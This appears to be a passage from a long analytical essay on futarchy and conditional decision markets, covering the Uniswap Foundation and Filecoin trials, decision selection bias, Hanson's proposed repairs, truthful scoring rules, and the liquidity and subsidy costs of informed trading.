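Schreder reports that Morpho's TVL averaged $207 million over the 30 days, 11.8% higher than expected. This implies an expected TVL of about $185 million, which is what Morpho had forecast in its own application, so the comparison is probably with Morpho's forecast. The traders may have settled on a similar number, since the application was public, but the 11.8% is not good evidence of how accurate they were.

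Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, lists the same result as "$207M +30-day trailing average TVL". The $207 million is the level of TVL, though it is easy to misread as growth. It was about $79 million above the $128 million that Liam, who submitted Morpho's application, had reported at the start.

The same update says that Morpho reached $140 million in September, a third less than the August average. Walsh doesn't say how the Foundation calculated the September figure. One possible explanation is that it left out borrowed money. The Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category* says that the official measure included it. If someone deposits $100 and a borrower takes $90 of it, the official measure still counts $100, while a measure without borrowed money counts the remaining $10.

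The other explanation is that depositors left. According to a proposal to Uniswap DAO (2025), TVL on Unichain as a whole fell from more than $900 million in July to nearly half that in early September. A fall from $207 million to $140 million would be smaller than the network's. But Walsh presents the $140 million as an achievement, which fits better with a change of definition.

Even the official figure is weak evidence of what the $100,000 did, because Morpho was already spending much more. Morpho's *MIP 103* had approved about $500,000 of rewards on Unichain over 12 weeks, with the weekly amount rising to $57,500 in the eighth week and then tapering off. Morpho had been live on Unichain for a month when it applied for the grant. If the rewards began around when the service launched, the weeks with the largest rewards fell within the 30 days that traders were forecasting, and Morpho paid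 out roughly $200,000 in that period from this programme alone. It later approved up to 135,000 more of its own tokens to taper the rewards more gradually, according to Morpho's *MIP 116*.

Of the $500,000, $250,000 came from a grant, probably the one of that size that Walsh lists among the Uniswap Foundation's own awards. If so, the Foundation's normal process had already given Morpho more than twice what Morpho won in the market.

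Euler also had its own rewards, on which it had spent more than $300,000 on Unichain by the time it applied, and it promised at least $150,000 more before the August deadline. Gauntlet, a risk-management firm, also ran a three-month campaign in 2025 to attract deposits to the whole network. It says short bursts of rewards usually increase TVL only temporarily. By shortening the period from three months to 30 days, the Foundation therefore made the result easier to influence with rewards that had no lasting effect.

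### The missing second round

The second market almost certainly never opened. The Foundation first scheduled it for 29 July to 1 August and then moved it to 11–15 August, with results due on 13 November. In its July newsletter, the Foundation still promised another round in August. In a newsletter of 12 September, Schreder described only the first market and called it a completed pilot. At the end of that month, Walsh listed Morpho's award as the programme's only result. Both would probably have mentioned two grants of $400,000 if the second market had awarded them.

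The Foundation's accounts are less conclusive. *Summary Q3'2025 Financials* (Radyushkin, 2025) reports $0.8 million in new grants for July to September, which equals the combined value of the two missing awards. But the figure could include both awards only if the Foundation recorded no other new grants that quarter, and it may have recorded Morpho's $100,000 in July.

The Foundation does not appear to have announced a cancellation or a reason. The problems Schreder mentions would have been good reasons to stop. So would the small number of traders, since the next round would have distributed eight times as much money. The fall in Unichain's TVL may also have changed the Foundation's priorities. By then it had committed $250,000 to Butter for the project, two and a half times the one grant the markets awarded.

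### Filecoin's markets on who would be funded

A smaller trial a few months before Optimism's also used the name futarchy, but its markets were on a different question, the outcome of a funding vote. Filecoin, a network for renting out computer storage, rewards projects for useful work they have already done, and voters called badgeholders decide how to divide the money. In November 2024 Filecoin and Gitcoin, an organisation that runs funding rounds, opened play-money markets on which projects would end up in the top or bottom 10% by funding. Gitcoin's *Prediction Markets Meet Public Goods* (2024) explains that badgeholders would see the forecasts so they could look more closely at any project where the traders disagreed with them.

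These markets forecast the badgeholders' votes, and the final payout did not depend on what any project had achieved. If the badgeholders gave a large reward to a useless project, traders who had predicted it would still profit. The forecasts could also be partly self-fulfilling, because badgeholders might give a project more money after seeing a high price.

The traders were not very good at predicting the votes either. According to *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets*, they expressed a clear view on four projects in the top-10% market and were right about two. The bottom-10% market attracted only about a third as many people, probably because many obscure projects had a similar chance of coming last. Many prices did not move even after the organisers had announced the results, when anyone could have made a guaranteed profit in play money. The organisers split the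 real reward, 200 of Filecoin's FIL tokens, equally between five top traders. One trader who had earned 2,510 units of play money in the top-10% market received 40 FIL, as did another who had earned only 75 in the bottom-10% market.

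## What a conditional price measures

MetaDAO, GnosisDAO and Kleros all treat the gap between the pass price and the fail price as the effect of a proposal. Strictly speaking, a pass price is a forecast of what the token will be worth if the proposal passes, and the reasons it passes may have their own connection to the token's value. In statistical notation, a conditional market rewards traders for estimating

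E[outcome | option chosen],

the expected outcome in the cases where the organisation ends up choosing the option. A decision-maker needs

E[outcome | do(option)],

the expected outcome if somebody simply imposed the option. These can be very different. People who have just been in hospital are more likely to die within a year than people who haven't, but mainly because they were already ill. Hanson calls the difference **decision selection bias** when it occurs in a decision market.

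### How the worse option can get the higher price

Suppose an organisation has to choose between two options. Option A succeeds 60% of the time. Option B has a 10% chance of being certain to succeed, and otherwise succeeds half the time, so its average is

0.10 × 1.00 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55.

Each option has its own conditional market, in which a contract pays $1 if the option succeeds. The organisation will choose the option whose contract has the higher price.

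If nobody can learn anything more about B, the contracts trade at 60 and 55 cents and A wins, as it should. Now suppose an engineer's report is due the day before the choice and will settle whether B is certain to succeed. If the report is good, B's price jumps to about $1 and B wins. If it is bad, B's price falls to 50 cents, A wins, and everyone who bought B gets their money back. Someone who pays 80 cents for B before the report gains 20 cents if the report is good and loses nothing if it is bad. A trader might therefore pay almost a dollar for B while still believing that it has only a 55% chance of success.

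This strange price does no harm, because the organisation doesn't choose until the report is out and traders have corrected the prices. It chooses B 10% of the time and A 90%, and succeeds in 64% of cases, a higher rate than if it always chose A.

The trouble starts when the organisation may have to choose before the report arrives. Say there is a two-in-three chance that the report comes first, and that traders expect B to win if it doesn't. The organisation can then end up with B in two ways. There is a 6.7% chance of a good report, after which B is certain to succeed, and a 33.3% chance of no report, in which case B succeeds 55% of the time. A contract on B is worth

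(0.067 × 1.00 + 0.333 × 0.55) / (0.067 + 0.333) = 0.625,

or 62.5 cents. This is more than A's 60 cents, so B does win if there is no report, and the organisation has taken a 55% chance of success over a 60% one. Every trader had the facts right.

| Chance that the report arrives in time | Price of B before the report | Choice if there is no report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 cents | A |
| One in four | About 60 cents | B about 27% of the time |
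| Two in three | 62.5 cents | B |
| Certain | Up to $1 | Cannot happen |

When the report has only a one-in-four chance of arriving in time, B's price stays close to A's 60 cents. If it fell below 60 cents, B could win only after a good report, so buying B would be almost free of risk and traders would push the price back up. If it rose above 60 cents, B would win without a report, but a contract on it would then be worth less than 60 cents, so the price would fall back. Small chance movements in the prices then decide which option wins. The bias favours options whose merits are uncertain and likely to become clearer, because buyers get their money back if bad news causes the option to be rejected.

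### Confounding when people decide

Advisory markets are more vulnerable to this problem because whatever persuades people to choose an option may also affect the outcome. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Hanson gave the example of a board that keeps its chief executive because it knows something good about the company.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) showed that the problem arises even when nobody has secret information. In its example, Americans want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely scenarios, and everybody knows what happens in each. North Korea attacks in two of them, whoever is president, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 under either candidate. But Clinton wins in three of the scenarios and Bush wins in four, and each group includes one attack.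 Traders will therefore correctly put the chance of an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. A voter who read those prices as the effects of electing each candidate would wrongly think Bush was safer.

A commenter objected that Kim's survival can influence the election only if people know about it beforehand. Once they knew, the two prices would agree, at 1/2 if he was still in power and zero if he wasn't. Anders_H replied that someone who trades before Kim's fate is known will still bet on the conditional chances. The same timing problem arose with the engineer's report.

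Anders_H considered two solutions. One was to commit the country in advance to following the market's result. The other was to run a separate market for each state of the confounder, such as one on the chance of an attack if Clinton wins and Kim survives, and then combine the results. That works for one known confounder, but ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, one per combination, and people may not agree on what the confounders are.

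The blogger Dynomight made the argument with a real market in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). On a site where people bet internet points, traders put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Either of two explanations could produce these prices. A no-fly zone might lead to an air war and then to nuclear war, or it might be that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would do other dangerous things as well. Dynomight later acknowledged that Anders_H, Abram Demski (2017) and the writer Lizka (2021) had already made essentially the same point.

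The problem is awkward for GnosisDAO because most of its votes are nearly unanimous. If a proposal is 97% likely to pass, traders learn almost nothing from its approval, so the pass price should be fairly reliable. The fail price is less reliable because it applies only if a vote that everyone expected to succeed fails. Suppose half of those failures happen because somebody has discovered a serious problem at Gnosis that cuts GNO's value by 20%. The fail price will then be 10% lower than the pass price even if the proposal has no effect, and that gap is well above Futarchy Labs' 1% threshold for a recommendation.

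Traders also have little reason to keep such a price accurate. A comment on *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* (2024) gives the example of an option priced at 10% that a trader thinks should be at 5%. If the organisation is unlikely to choose the option, the exchange will probably reverse the trade, so the trader has little to gain from correcting the price.

### Letting the market decide

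Making the market binding, as Anders_H proposed, stops the board's secrets and the voters' moods from influencing the decision. Dynomight argued in 2025 that the bias remains, because the closing price contains information that each trader lacks while trading.

Suppose a bent coin has either a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, and the two are equally likely. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. If a laser scan will measure the coin before the flip, and the bet stands only if heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the buyer gets a refund whenever the coin is the 20% one. Dynomight argues that a market full of people who have studied the coin works like a less accurate scanner. If the bet stands only when the final price is high, then a high final price is evidence that the coin is the 60% one, and traders will pay more than 40 cents in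 advance.

Some readers replied that this reasoning fails for the trader who pushes the price past the threshold. A trader who raises the price from 49 to 51 cents without new information can't treat the new price as evidence that somebody else has examined the coin. This is a good objection, and it explains why B's price got stuck near 60 cents in the example above when the report was unlikely to arrive. But as the two-in-three case shows, this effect limits the bias without eliminating it.

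A more ambitious argument is that a binding market can create a confounder of its own. Suppose a DAO considers paying for a lavish conference that will do nothing for its business. If traders believe that the market approves such things only when the DAO is doing well, they will treat approval as good news about the DAO. The pass price could then be higher than the fail price, which would get the conference approved. This requires traders to hold private information about the DAO's health that the price doesn't yet reflect, since otherwise they would learn nothing from approval. That is plausible in a thin market with a few insiders, but I know of no decision at MetaDAO or elsewhere that clearly went wrong this way.

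Dynomight also offered a theorem to show that no payout formula can solve the problem. Let *x* be what a trader pays for a contract, *y* the market's final price and *z* the outcome. The contract pays *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), which can be any function, except that the exchange must refund *x* whenever *y* is below some cutoff.

Suppose two traders agree that there is a 30% chance of the price finishing above the cutoff, and that the option would then succeed 80% of the time. They disagree about the other 70% of cases. If somebody imposed the option in those cases, one trader thinks it would succeed half the time, and the other thinks 10% of the time. Their overall estimates for the option are

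0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

But the two traders disagree only about cases in which both would get a refund, so every possible contract is worth the same to both. No price can therefore reveal which belief a trader holds. After a reader found a gap in the theorem, Dynomight tightened it to require that the traders agree about the full range of prices and outcomes above the cutoff, not just the average outcome.

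The theorem is correct, but it shows only that one refundable contract can't reveal the expected result of imposing an option. Futarchy needs only to rank the options correctly, and the market for the other option supplies some of the missing information. The ranking can also be wrong, as the two-in-three example shows, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The theorem also assumes that trades are always refunded if the price is below the cutoff, so it doesn't apply if the organisation sometimes chooses low-priced options at random.

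### The Manifold experiments

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Bailey would reveal which kind coin B was 24 hours before trading closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the other market. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in Manifold's newsletter, B's price quickly rose to 90%. Another user opened markets for betting on the two coins' prices, hoping to correct the error, but B's price stayed far above A's.

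Dynomight had predicted this, and traders were right to do it. Under these rules B could win only if it always landed heads, so a contract on B was worth nearly a dollar. But as an estimate of the chance of heads if somebody simply flipped B, 90% was 31 percentage points too high.

The design did not force a bad decision, because the revelation came before the close. Choosing A when B turned out to be all tails gave a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or 83.6%, chance of heads overall. Dynomight therefore described a version in which the biased price would last until the end. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and anything else does nothing. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first, so by the same calculation as before, B should trade at about

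0.59 / (0.50 × 0.59 + 0.50) = 0.74.

If the market closes first, the organiser flips B. With these coins, this mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, since A is barely better. But the organiser would still flip B if A landed heads 70% of the time, and the mistake would then lower the chance of heads by 11 points.

Manifold's newsletter argues that the experiment is artificial because it requires exactly known odds, a revelation before trading closes, and a decision that follows the market automatically. Exact odds are rare, but the bias doesn't depend on them. Traders only need to expect to learn more about one option soon, which is normal when a proposal is under public debate. In a binding market, the decision follows the market automatically by design.

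The other Manifold experiment was a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors between a user called Tumbles and the market. Each round had three markets on whether Manifold would win the match, one for each move it could play. At each round's deadline, 4:20 pm Pacific time, Manifold played the move with the highest price, and the other two markets were void. Tumbles chose a move before opening each round's markets, sent it to a trusted third party, and posted a coded fingerprint of it so that anyone could check the move later. Tumbles could also bet in the markets, except in the last 12 hours before each deadline.

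The market won 4–3. The newsletter rightly doesn't treat this as a meaningful test, because random moves would win such a match half the time. The match also posed little risk of selection bias, because Tumbles had already fixed the move and no new evidence about it was due between the final prices and the decision.

### Hanson's repairs

Hanson has known about decision selection bias since futarchy was first proposed. He discussed it in a 1999 talk, and his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a potential problem alongside thin markets and incentives to bias the price. In his reply to Dynomight, he says the bias arises only when information appears after traders have set the prices and somebody then uses that information to decide. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he accepts that both coin markets would produce badly biased prices and that acting on a naive reading of them would be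 a mistake, but he thinks practical systems can avoid this sequence.

Hanson also thinks the problem is rare. *Decision Selection Bias* considers a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. It plots the company's value if the board dismisses the executive against its value if the board keeps them, and treats every point in an oval as equally likely. Traders know only the oval, while the board knows the exact point. At the oval's centre, the company is worth more if the board dismisses the executive. But the board will keep the executive only at points where keeping them is better, and averaging over those points makes keeping them look like the better choice. Hanson chose this oval as a worst case, and shows that many others give the right answer. But the share of ovals that mislead does not measure how often real proposals would, and people who understand the bias can write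 proposals that exploit it.

One fix is to let people trade if they have the decision-makers' information. If board members know that the chief executive is about to sign a large contract, they can buy until the prices reflect it, and traders will learn nothing new from the board's later decision. This could work for a small board if its members have enough money and the law allows them to trade, but it works less well for a token vote. When GnosisDAO's holders vote, much of the missing information is what thousands of other people will think once the debate ends, and nobody can trade on that in advance. Voters who trade also have a reason to vote for whichever result makes their trades take effect.

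Another fix is to announce exactly when the decision will happen, so that traders needn't fear late news. If the organisation in the earlier example had a fixed closing time and no report had appeared by the final minutes, B's price would fall to 55 cents and A would win. But decision markets usually use a time-weighted average instead of the price in the final minutes, and this brings the problem back.

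Suppose the average covers three days and the engineer's report always arrives halfway through. After a bad report, B is worth 50 cents for the second half. If B traded above 70 cents in the first half, its average would be above 60 and it would beat A even after a bad report. If it traded below 70 cents, it could win only after a good report, so people would buy. The early price should therefore settle at about 70 cents, which makes B's average about equal to A's after a bad report. In theory, B would then win about one time in six even though everyone would already know it was worse by ten percentage points.

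Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short period and offering extra rewards for information just before it, so that any news comes out first. But a short period is cheaper to manipulate. Moving Kleros to a five-day average, as Futarchy Labs proposed, would make manipulation more expensive but give more weight to prices set before all the news was out. GnosisDAO's pilot is more exposed to late news, because voting on GIP-145 continued for eight days after the averages stopped, and new information could influence votes throughout that time.

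For organisations that don't know when they will need to decide, Hanson proposes adding "wait" as an option. Just before each chance to act, the organisation would run markets on choosing A, choosing B and deciding later. This gives the right answer in the two-in-three example. Without a report, A is worth 60 cents and B 55, while waiting is worth about 63 cents, since it usually lets the organisation see the report first. The price of B no longer includes the chance of a good report, because the exchange will reverse all trades in B before the report arrives.

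This looks like the best of Hanson's repairs in theory, but it requires new markets at every step. Traders must also estimate the value of "wait", which depends on how good the later decisions will be. With MetaDAO's trading windows, three rounds of waiting would take nine days.

### Rejecting some proposals at random

If an option is chosen at random, traders can infer nothing about its merits from the choice. In an early version of this idea, Hanson imagined a decision-maker rolling two dice and, on a double one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change policy. The useful prices are those conditional on both the double one and the result of the coin flip. Each combination has only a 1 in 72 chance of occurring.

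Because adopting bad policies at random could be expensive, Hanson now suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though not necessarily of what happens with it.

Whether this repair works depends on what share of the rejections are random. Suppose the market has an even chance of rejecting a proposal because its pass price is too low. Random rejection adds 2.5 percentage points, so fewer than one rejection in twenty is random, and the fail price still mostly describes cases that the market selected. A commenter on Hanson's post noticed this problem and asked whether the market would need to be conditional on a random decision. If the proposal is instead 97% likely to pass on price, about 62% of rejections are random. The repair therefore helps most with proposals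 that are nearly certain to pass, where the fail price is otherwise least reliable.

Letting only random rejections count would make the fail price much less biased, but the exchange would reverse more than 97% of the trades in the even-chance example. Few people would research a proposal for such a small chance of being paid.

### What truthful prices require

Computer scientists asked whether an expert who cares only about being paid for accuracy has a reason to tell the truth when the decision depends on the expert's forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee truthful forecasts under the most natural decision rule, which is to choose whatever option the forecasts favour.

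An expert earns money only on the option the organisation chooses. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the expert says so, the company switches to wind, the correction to solar is never scored, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the expert considers the worse investment. The false forecast for wind is then void, and under a standard scoring rule the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting solar.

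This problem differs from the one in the engineer's report because no news arrives and the expert knows that the two final forecasts can't both be honest. But both problems arise because nobody is penalised for mistakes about options the organisation doesn't choose.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can always reward truthful forecasts only if every option has some chance of selection, however good or bad it looks. The proof resembles Dynomight's theorem. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option will receive the same payments for the same forecasts, so the payments can't favour the truth for both. Conversely, any rule that gives every option some chance can be made to work by dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen:

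payment = ordinary score / probability of choosing that option.

Suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest expert's correction to solar now counts only 5% of the time, but the reward is 20 times as large, so the correction is still worth 2/9 of a point on average. Lying about wind would make the company more likely to choose solar but would shrink the reward for the solar correction by the same proportion. The expert would also lose 0.32 points on average by lying, because the company might choose wind and score the false forecast, so the expert does better by telling the truth.

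Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions that the assistant rarely marks. But if a question with a one-in-ten chance of being marked counts ten times as much, students have reason to work equally on every question.

The drawback is that the payments can be very large. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that the operator's worst possible loss grows without limit as an option's chance of selection approaches zero. A two-outcome market that could cost its operator at most $693 under the ordinary scoring rule could cost $69,300 for an option with a 1% chance of being selected. The average cost doesn't rise, because the operator pays the larger sum only 1% of the time, but somebody has to have the money ready. Traders' losses grow in the same way as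 their gains, so they need more collateral too.

Wang's *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (2020) proposes an insurance arrangement that transfers the operator's risk to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that traders don't need to know the exact chance that each option will be chosen, as long as they trust that every option has some chance. Dynomight's 2022 essay suggests spreading the cost over many decisions. An organisation could collect a hundred proposals, open markets on all of them, and pick five at random to carry out as controlled trials. It would pay traders according to the results of those five, return the money bet on the other 95, and use the prices from those 95 markets as advice.

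For a treasury, though, the biggest obstacle is the random choices. If every rejected proposal had a 1% chance of passing anyway, the failed attempt to take $1.5 million from Umbra would have been worth $15,000 on average, and anyone with enough tokens to stake could have tried again. Hanson's random rejections avoid this danger, but proposals the market rejects would never take effect, so nobody would test their pass prices. Random changes to a single fee or rate would be far less dangerous.

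An organisation can avoid randomness by asking forecasters for less or by paying them differently. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that when an expert's report determines the decision, the organisation can reliably learn only how well the recommended option will do. That may be enough, since Chen and colleagues show that a single expert will recommend the best option if the payment rises with the decision-maker's own result, such as a small share of the profit. Holders of a DAO's token already have this kind of incentive, which may offset some of the temptation to mislead, but traders without the token do not.

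*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest between two or more forecasters. The decision-maker accepts the most optimistic forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. A forecaster who gets an option chosen by exaggerating its prospects loses to a more accurate rival once the result is known. In equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the right option without randomizing. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists this among several known solutions to the problem, including compensating experts for decisions they dislike and scoring them on a related outcome that doesn't depend on the choice. None of the blockchain trials described so far has used any of these methods.

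### Do people exploit the incentive to lie?

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether real people behave as the theory predicts. They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, an online job site, and dropped nearly half for failing a test on the rules. The rest traded for eight rounds and earned about $2.50 each. Each round had two urns of 100 balls, and each urn held either 32 or 68 black ones. Participants knew the contents. An imaginary decision-maker wanted to draw a black ball but could learn about the contents only from the prices in two markets.

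In the first experiment, each participant traded alone against a market scoring rule. Some manipulated the prices when the decision-maker always, or nearly always, chose the urn with the higher price. The second experiment added one other trader, and the manipulation disappeared. Neither trader could be sure of trading last, so anyone who set a false price might lose money. A rule that sometimes chose the lower-priced urn should in theory have made people more honest, but it led to more wrong decisions than simply following the prices.

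This is encouraging for ordinary decision markets, but the evidence has limits. The researchers tested the partly random rule only on people trading alone, so the experiments do not show how it performs when traders compete. The rule also does not seem to have improved honesty enough to make up for the bad choices built into it. Participants knew what was in both urns from the start, so no news could arrive between the prices and the decision. The experiments tested the temptation to lie, as in the wind power example, but not the bias that raised coin B's price to 90%.

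## Finding enough informed traders

In the experiments by Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, every trader knew exactly what was in both urns. In a real decision market, somebody has to research the proposal, and few people will spend a day doing that unless they expect to earn more than the day is worth to them.

Informed traders have to profit from other traders or from a subsidy. In the Cato Institute interview, Hanson divides traders into wolves, who know something, and sheep, who trade for some other reason. Wolves can't expect to profit from each other, so they trade where there are sheep. The sheep include people saving for retirement in the stock market and sports fans in public prediction markets. According to a 2026 Asterisk article, sports account for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. A decision market on a DAO's choice of auditor has very few sheep to attract informed traders.

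The head of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch searched Kalshi and Polymarket for markets that might help someone make a decision. Only 6,797 of about 194,000 qualified. Serious questions can attract very little money. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged $8,000 in trades. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them put the chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in late December at 3%, and cases did pass that number.

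Deciding more proposals by market worsens the shortage of informed traders. Research on one proposal is often useless for the next, and a DAO that opens twice as many markets doesn't get twice as many people following it closely.

### What a correct forecast earns

In a pass pool with 100,000 pass tokens and 100,000 pass dollars, the price is $1.00. Suppose a trader is the only one to work out that the proposal would raise the token's value by 0.5%. She can buy until the price reaches $1.005. She would spend about $250 and, if the proposal passes, expect a profit of 62 cents before fees. A 0.3% trading fee would cost her 75 cents.

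For small errors in the price, the profit from correcting them is roughly

*L* × *δ*² / 4,

where *L* is the number of dollars in the pool and *δ* is the size of the error. Because the error is squared, a proposal with ten times the effect offers about a hundred times the profit. A 5% effect would earn her about $61 in the same pool.

Cancelled trades reduce her expected profit further. If the proposal has an even chance of passing, that profit halves, but her research costs the same. A critic who discovers that a proposal is harmful can sell pass tokens, but if the sales cause the proposal to fail, the exchange reverses them and the critic earns nothing from trading. A critic who owns 1% of the organisation's tokens still gets 1% of the benefit of blocking the proposal, which is the same weak incentive that voters have.

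Traders also need to leave money in the market. In a 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, *Systems of governance built on prediction markets*, Hanson describes the cost of an informed trade as the money needed to move the price multiplied by the time until others catch on and the trader can sell. At 4% interest, keeping $10,000 in a market costs about $3 for three days and $99 for 90 days. Shabashev notes in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) that many blockchain markets use digital dollars that pay no interest, so traders lose what they could have earned elsewhere. This cost matters much more for metric-based futarchy than for MetaDAO's three-day markets.

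### A 0.5% effect in a token that moves 5% a day

Now suppose the pool is so large that the trader can buy 10,000 pass tokens at $1.00 without moving the price. She buys a day before trading closes and plans to sell as soon as the proposal passes. If she is right about the 0.5%, she expects to gain $50. But if the token typically moves 5% in a day, news unrelated to the proposal will typically change her result by $500. Even though her forecast is correct, she will lose money in about 46% of the cases where the proposal passes.

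The obvious hedge is to borrow 10,000 ordinary tokens and sell them at $1.00. If the proposal passes, she repays the loan with the tokens she bought and ends with nothing, no matter how the price has moved. The hedge protects her from general price moves, but it also cancels her bet on the proposal's effect.

Selling fail tokens doesn't help either. After a 5% overnight rise in the token, she gains $500 on her pass tokens if the proposal passes and loses $500 on the fail tokens she sold if it doesn't.

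She can hedge only the moves that the token shares with the wider crypto market, which she does by betting against ether. Suppose shared moves are typically 4% a day and moves specific to the organisation are 3%. Independent moves combine by their squares, so together they produce the token's total of 5% (4² + 3² = 5²). But if the proposal fails, the exchange reverses her purchase and leaves the ether bet in place, which exposes her to a risk she didn't have before.

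The table shows the typical size of the unrelated gains and losses on her $10,000 position. The last column assumes an even chance of passing.

| Hedge | If the proposal passes | If it fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $0 | $354 |
| Full bet against ether | $300 | $400 | $354 |
| Half-size bet against ether | $361 | $200 | $292 |
| Bet against ether that the exchange also reverses on failure | $300 | $0 | $212 |

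The full hedge doesn't reduce her overall risk. The best hedge requires a conditional market in ether, with pass ether and fail ether. Even with that hedge, she is risking $212 for an average profit of $25. The remaining risk comes from news about the organisation itself, which only its own token tracks closely. She would need around 288 proposals like this before her profits were likely to stand out from luck, or 800 without a hedge.

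### Minimum viable liquidity

*Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by someone who traded for Kalshi's market-making business, gives a rule of thumb for how much trading a market must support before anyone will correct its price:

minimum viable liquidity = cost of expertise / price gap.

The cost of expertise is the smallest expected profit that would persuade an informed person to take part. The price gap is the difference between the current price and the right one. If the person wants $500 and the price is off by 0.5%, they must be able to trade $100,000 before the price corrects. An automated pool has to hold much more than that, because every purchase narrows the gap. By the earlier formula, the pass pool would need about $80 million in pass dollars and the same value in tokens. For a proposal with a 5% effect, it would need about $800,000 of each. If the proposal has an even chance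 of passing, all these amounts double.

The essay's own conclusion is much more optimistic, and good data support it. The essay covers 149 Kalshi markets on American inflation, where volume ranged from seven contracts to more than 11 million. Differences in volume explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. In 2022, casual traders lost money to a few people who had built detailed models of the inflation figures, and most of the casual traders then left. By mid-2024 perhaps five or ten serious traders remained, but the forecasts were still good because updating a finished model took only about an hour a month.

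Inflation is an unusually favourable case. The government publishes the figure every month using much the same method, so a trader can build one model and profit from it for years. Casual traders' early losses also made that model worth building. Most of a DAO's proposals are new questions that need new research, and there is no early crowd of casual traders whose losses would make that research worthwhile.

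In Asterisk's data, markets that lasted at least 90 days tended to be more accurate when they had more trading, but there was no clear relationship in shorter markets. Popular questions may differ from obscure ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that extra trading improved the forecasts.

### The subsidy bill

If a market has too few uninformed traders for informed ones to profit from, an organisation can subsidise it with its own money. With a market scoring rule and *b* = $10,000, the organisation can lose up to $6,931 on a market with two outcomes. If it makes 200 decisions a year, with two markets for each, it risks about $2.8 million. Splitting its deposits into pass dollars and fail dollars reduces that to about $1.4 million.

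The average loss should be far smaller. If traders move an UP token from 50 to 60 cents, and 60 cents is the right price, the operator loses $201 on average, or about $40,000 over 200 decisions. But the traders as a group can expect to earn only that $201 from the subsidy. To offer them $500 for a day's research, the operator would have to raise *b* to about $25,000. It could then lose up to about $3.5 million in a year, even with split deposits.

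Whether better forecasts are worth this much depends on how often they change a decision. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a review written for the lending company Upstart, notes that even an accurate forecast normally has negligible value if it doesn't change a decision. In the table, the markets correct one decision in ten, and each correction is worth 0.5% of the value at stake.

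| Organisation | Value at stake | Gain from one correction | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average DAO using decision markets, by Galaxy's estimate | $2.3 million | $11,500 | $1,150 |
| A DAO with $10 million of tokens | $10 million | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| GnosisDAO in June 2026 | $280 million | $1.4 million | $140,000 |

At $500 per decision, even the smallest organisation would make a net gain on average, though it would have to set aside far more than the advice is worth. But 0.5% is a large effect for a routine decision. If a typical correction were worth 0.05%, the average DAO would gain only $115 per decision, less than the cost of the research. The subsidy makes sense for GnosisDAO in either case, provided that the markets correct one decision in ten. That seems unlikely for its 2026 votes, in which nearly everybody usually agreed.

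Real budgets have been about the same size per market. *InfoFi Domain* (McKenzie-Landell, 2025), a funding request for Butter's markets on Ethereum, proposed subsidies of $5,000 to $10,000 each. The plan was to close any market with less than $10,000 in volume or fewer than ten forecasters by its fourth week. In *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014), Hanson guessed that it would cost about $1 million, or $2,000 per company, to set up markets on whether to replace the chief executives of the Fortune 500, decisions that could be worth billions.

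### Secrets and betting law

The people who know most about a decision often work for the organisation making it, which can't show outsiders everything they know. To let outsiders judge two possible products, a company would have to publish its costs, customers and plans, which its competitors could also read. If it keeps them private, outsiders will reasonably fear that anyone willing to trade with them is an employee with better information. MetaDAO publishes far more than most companies, but its team still wanted to negotiate token sales in private.

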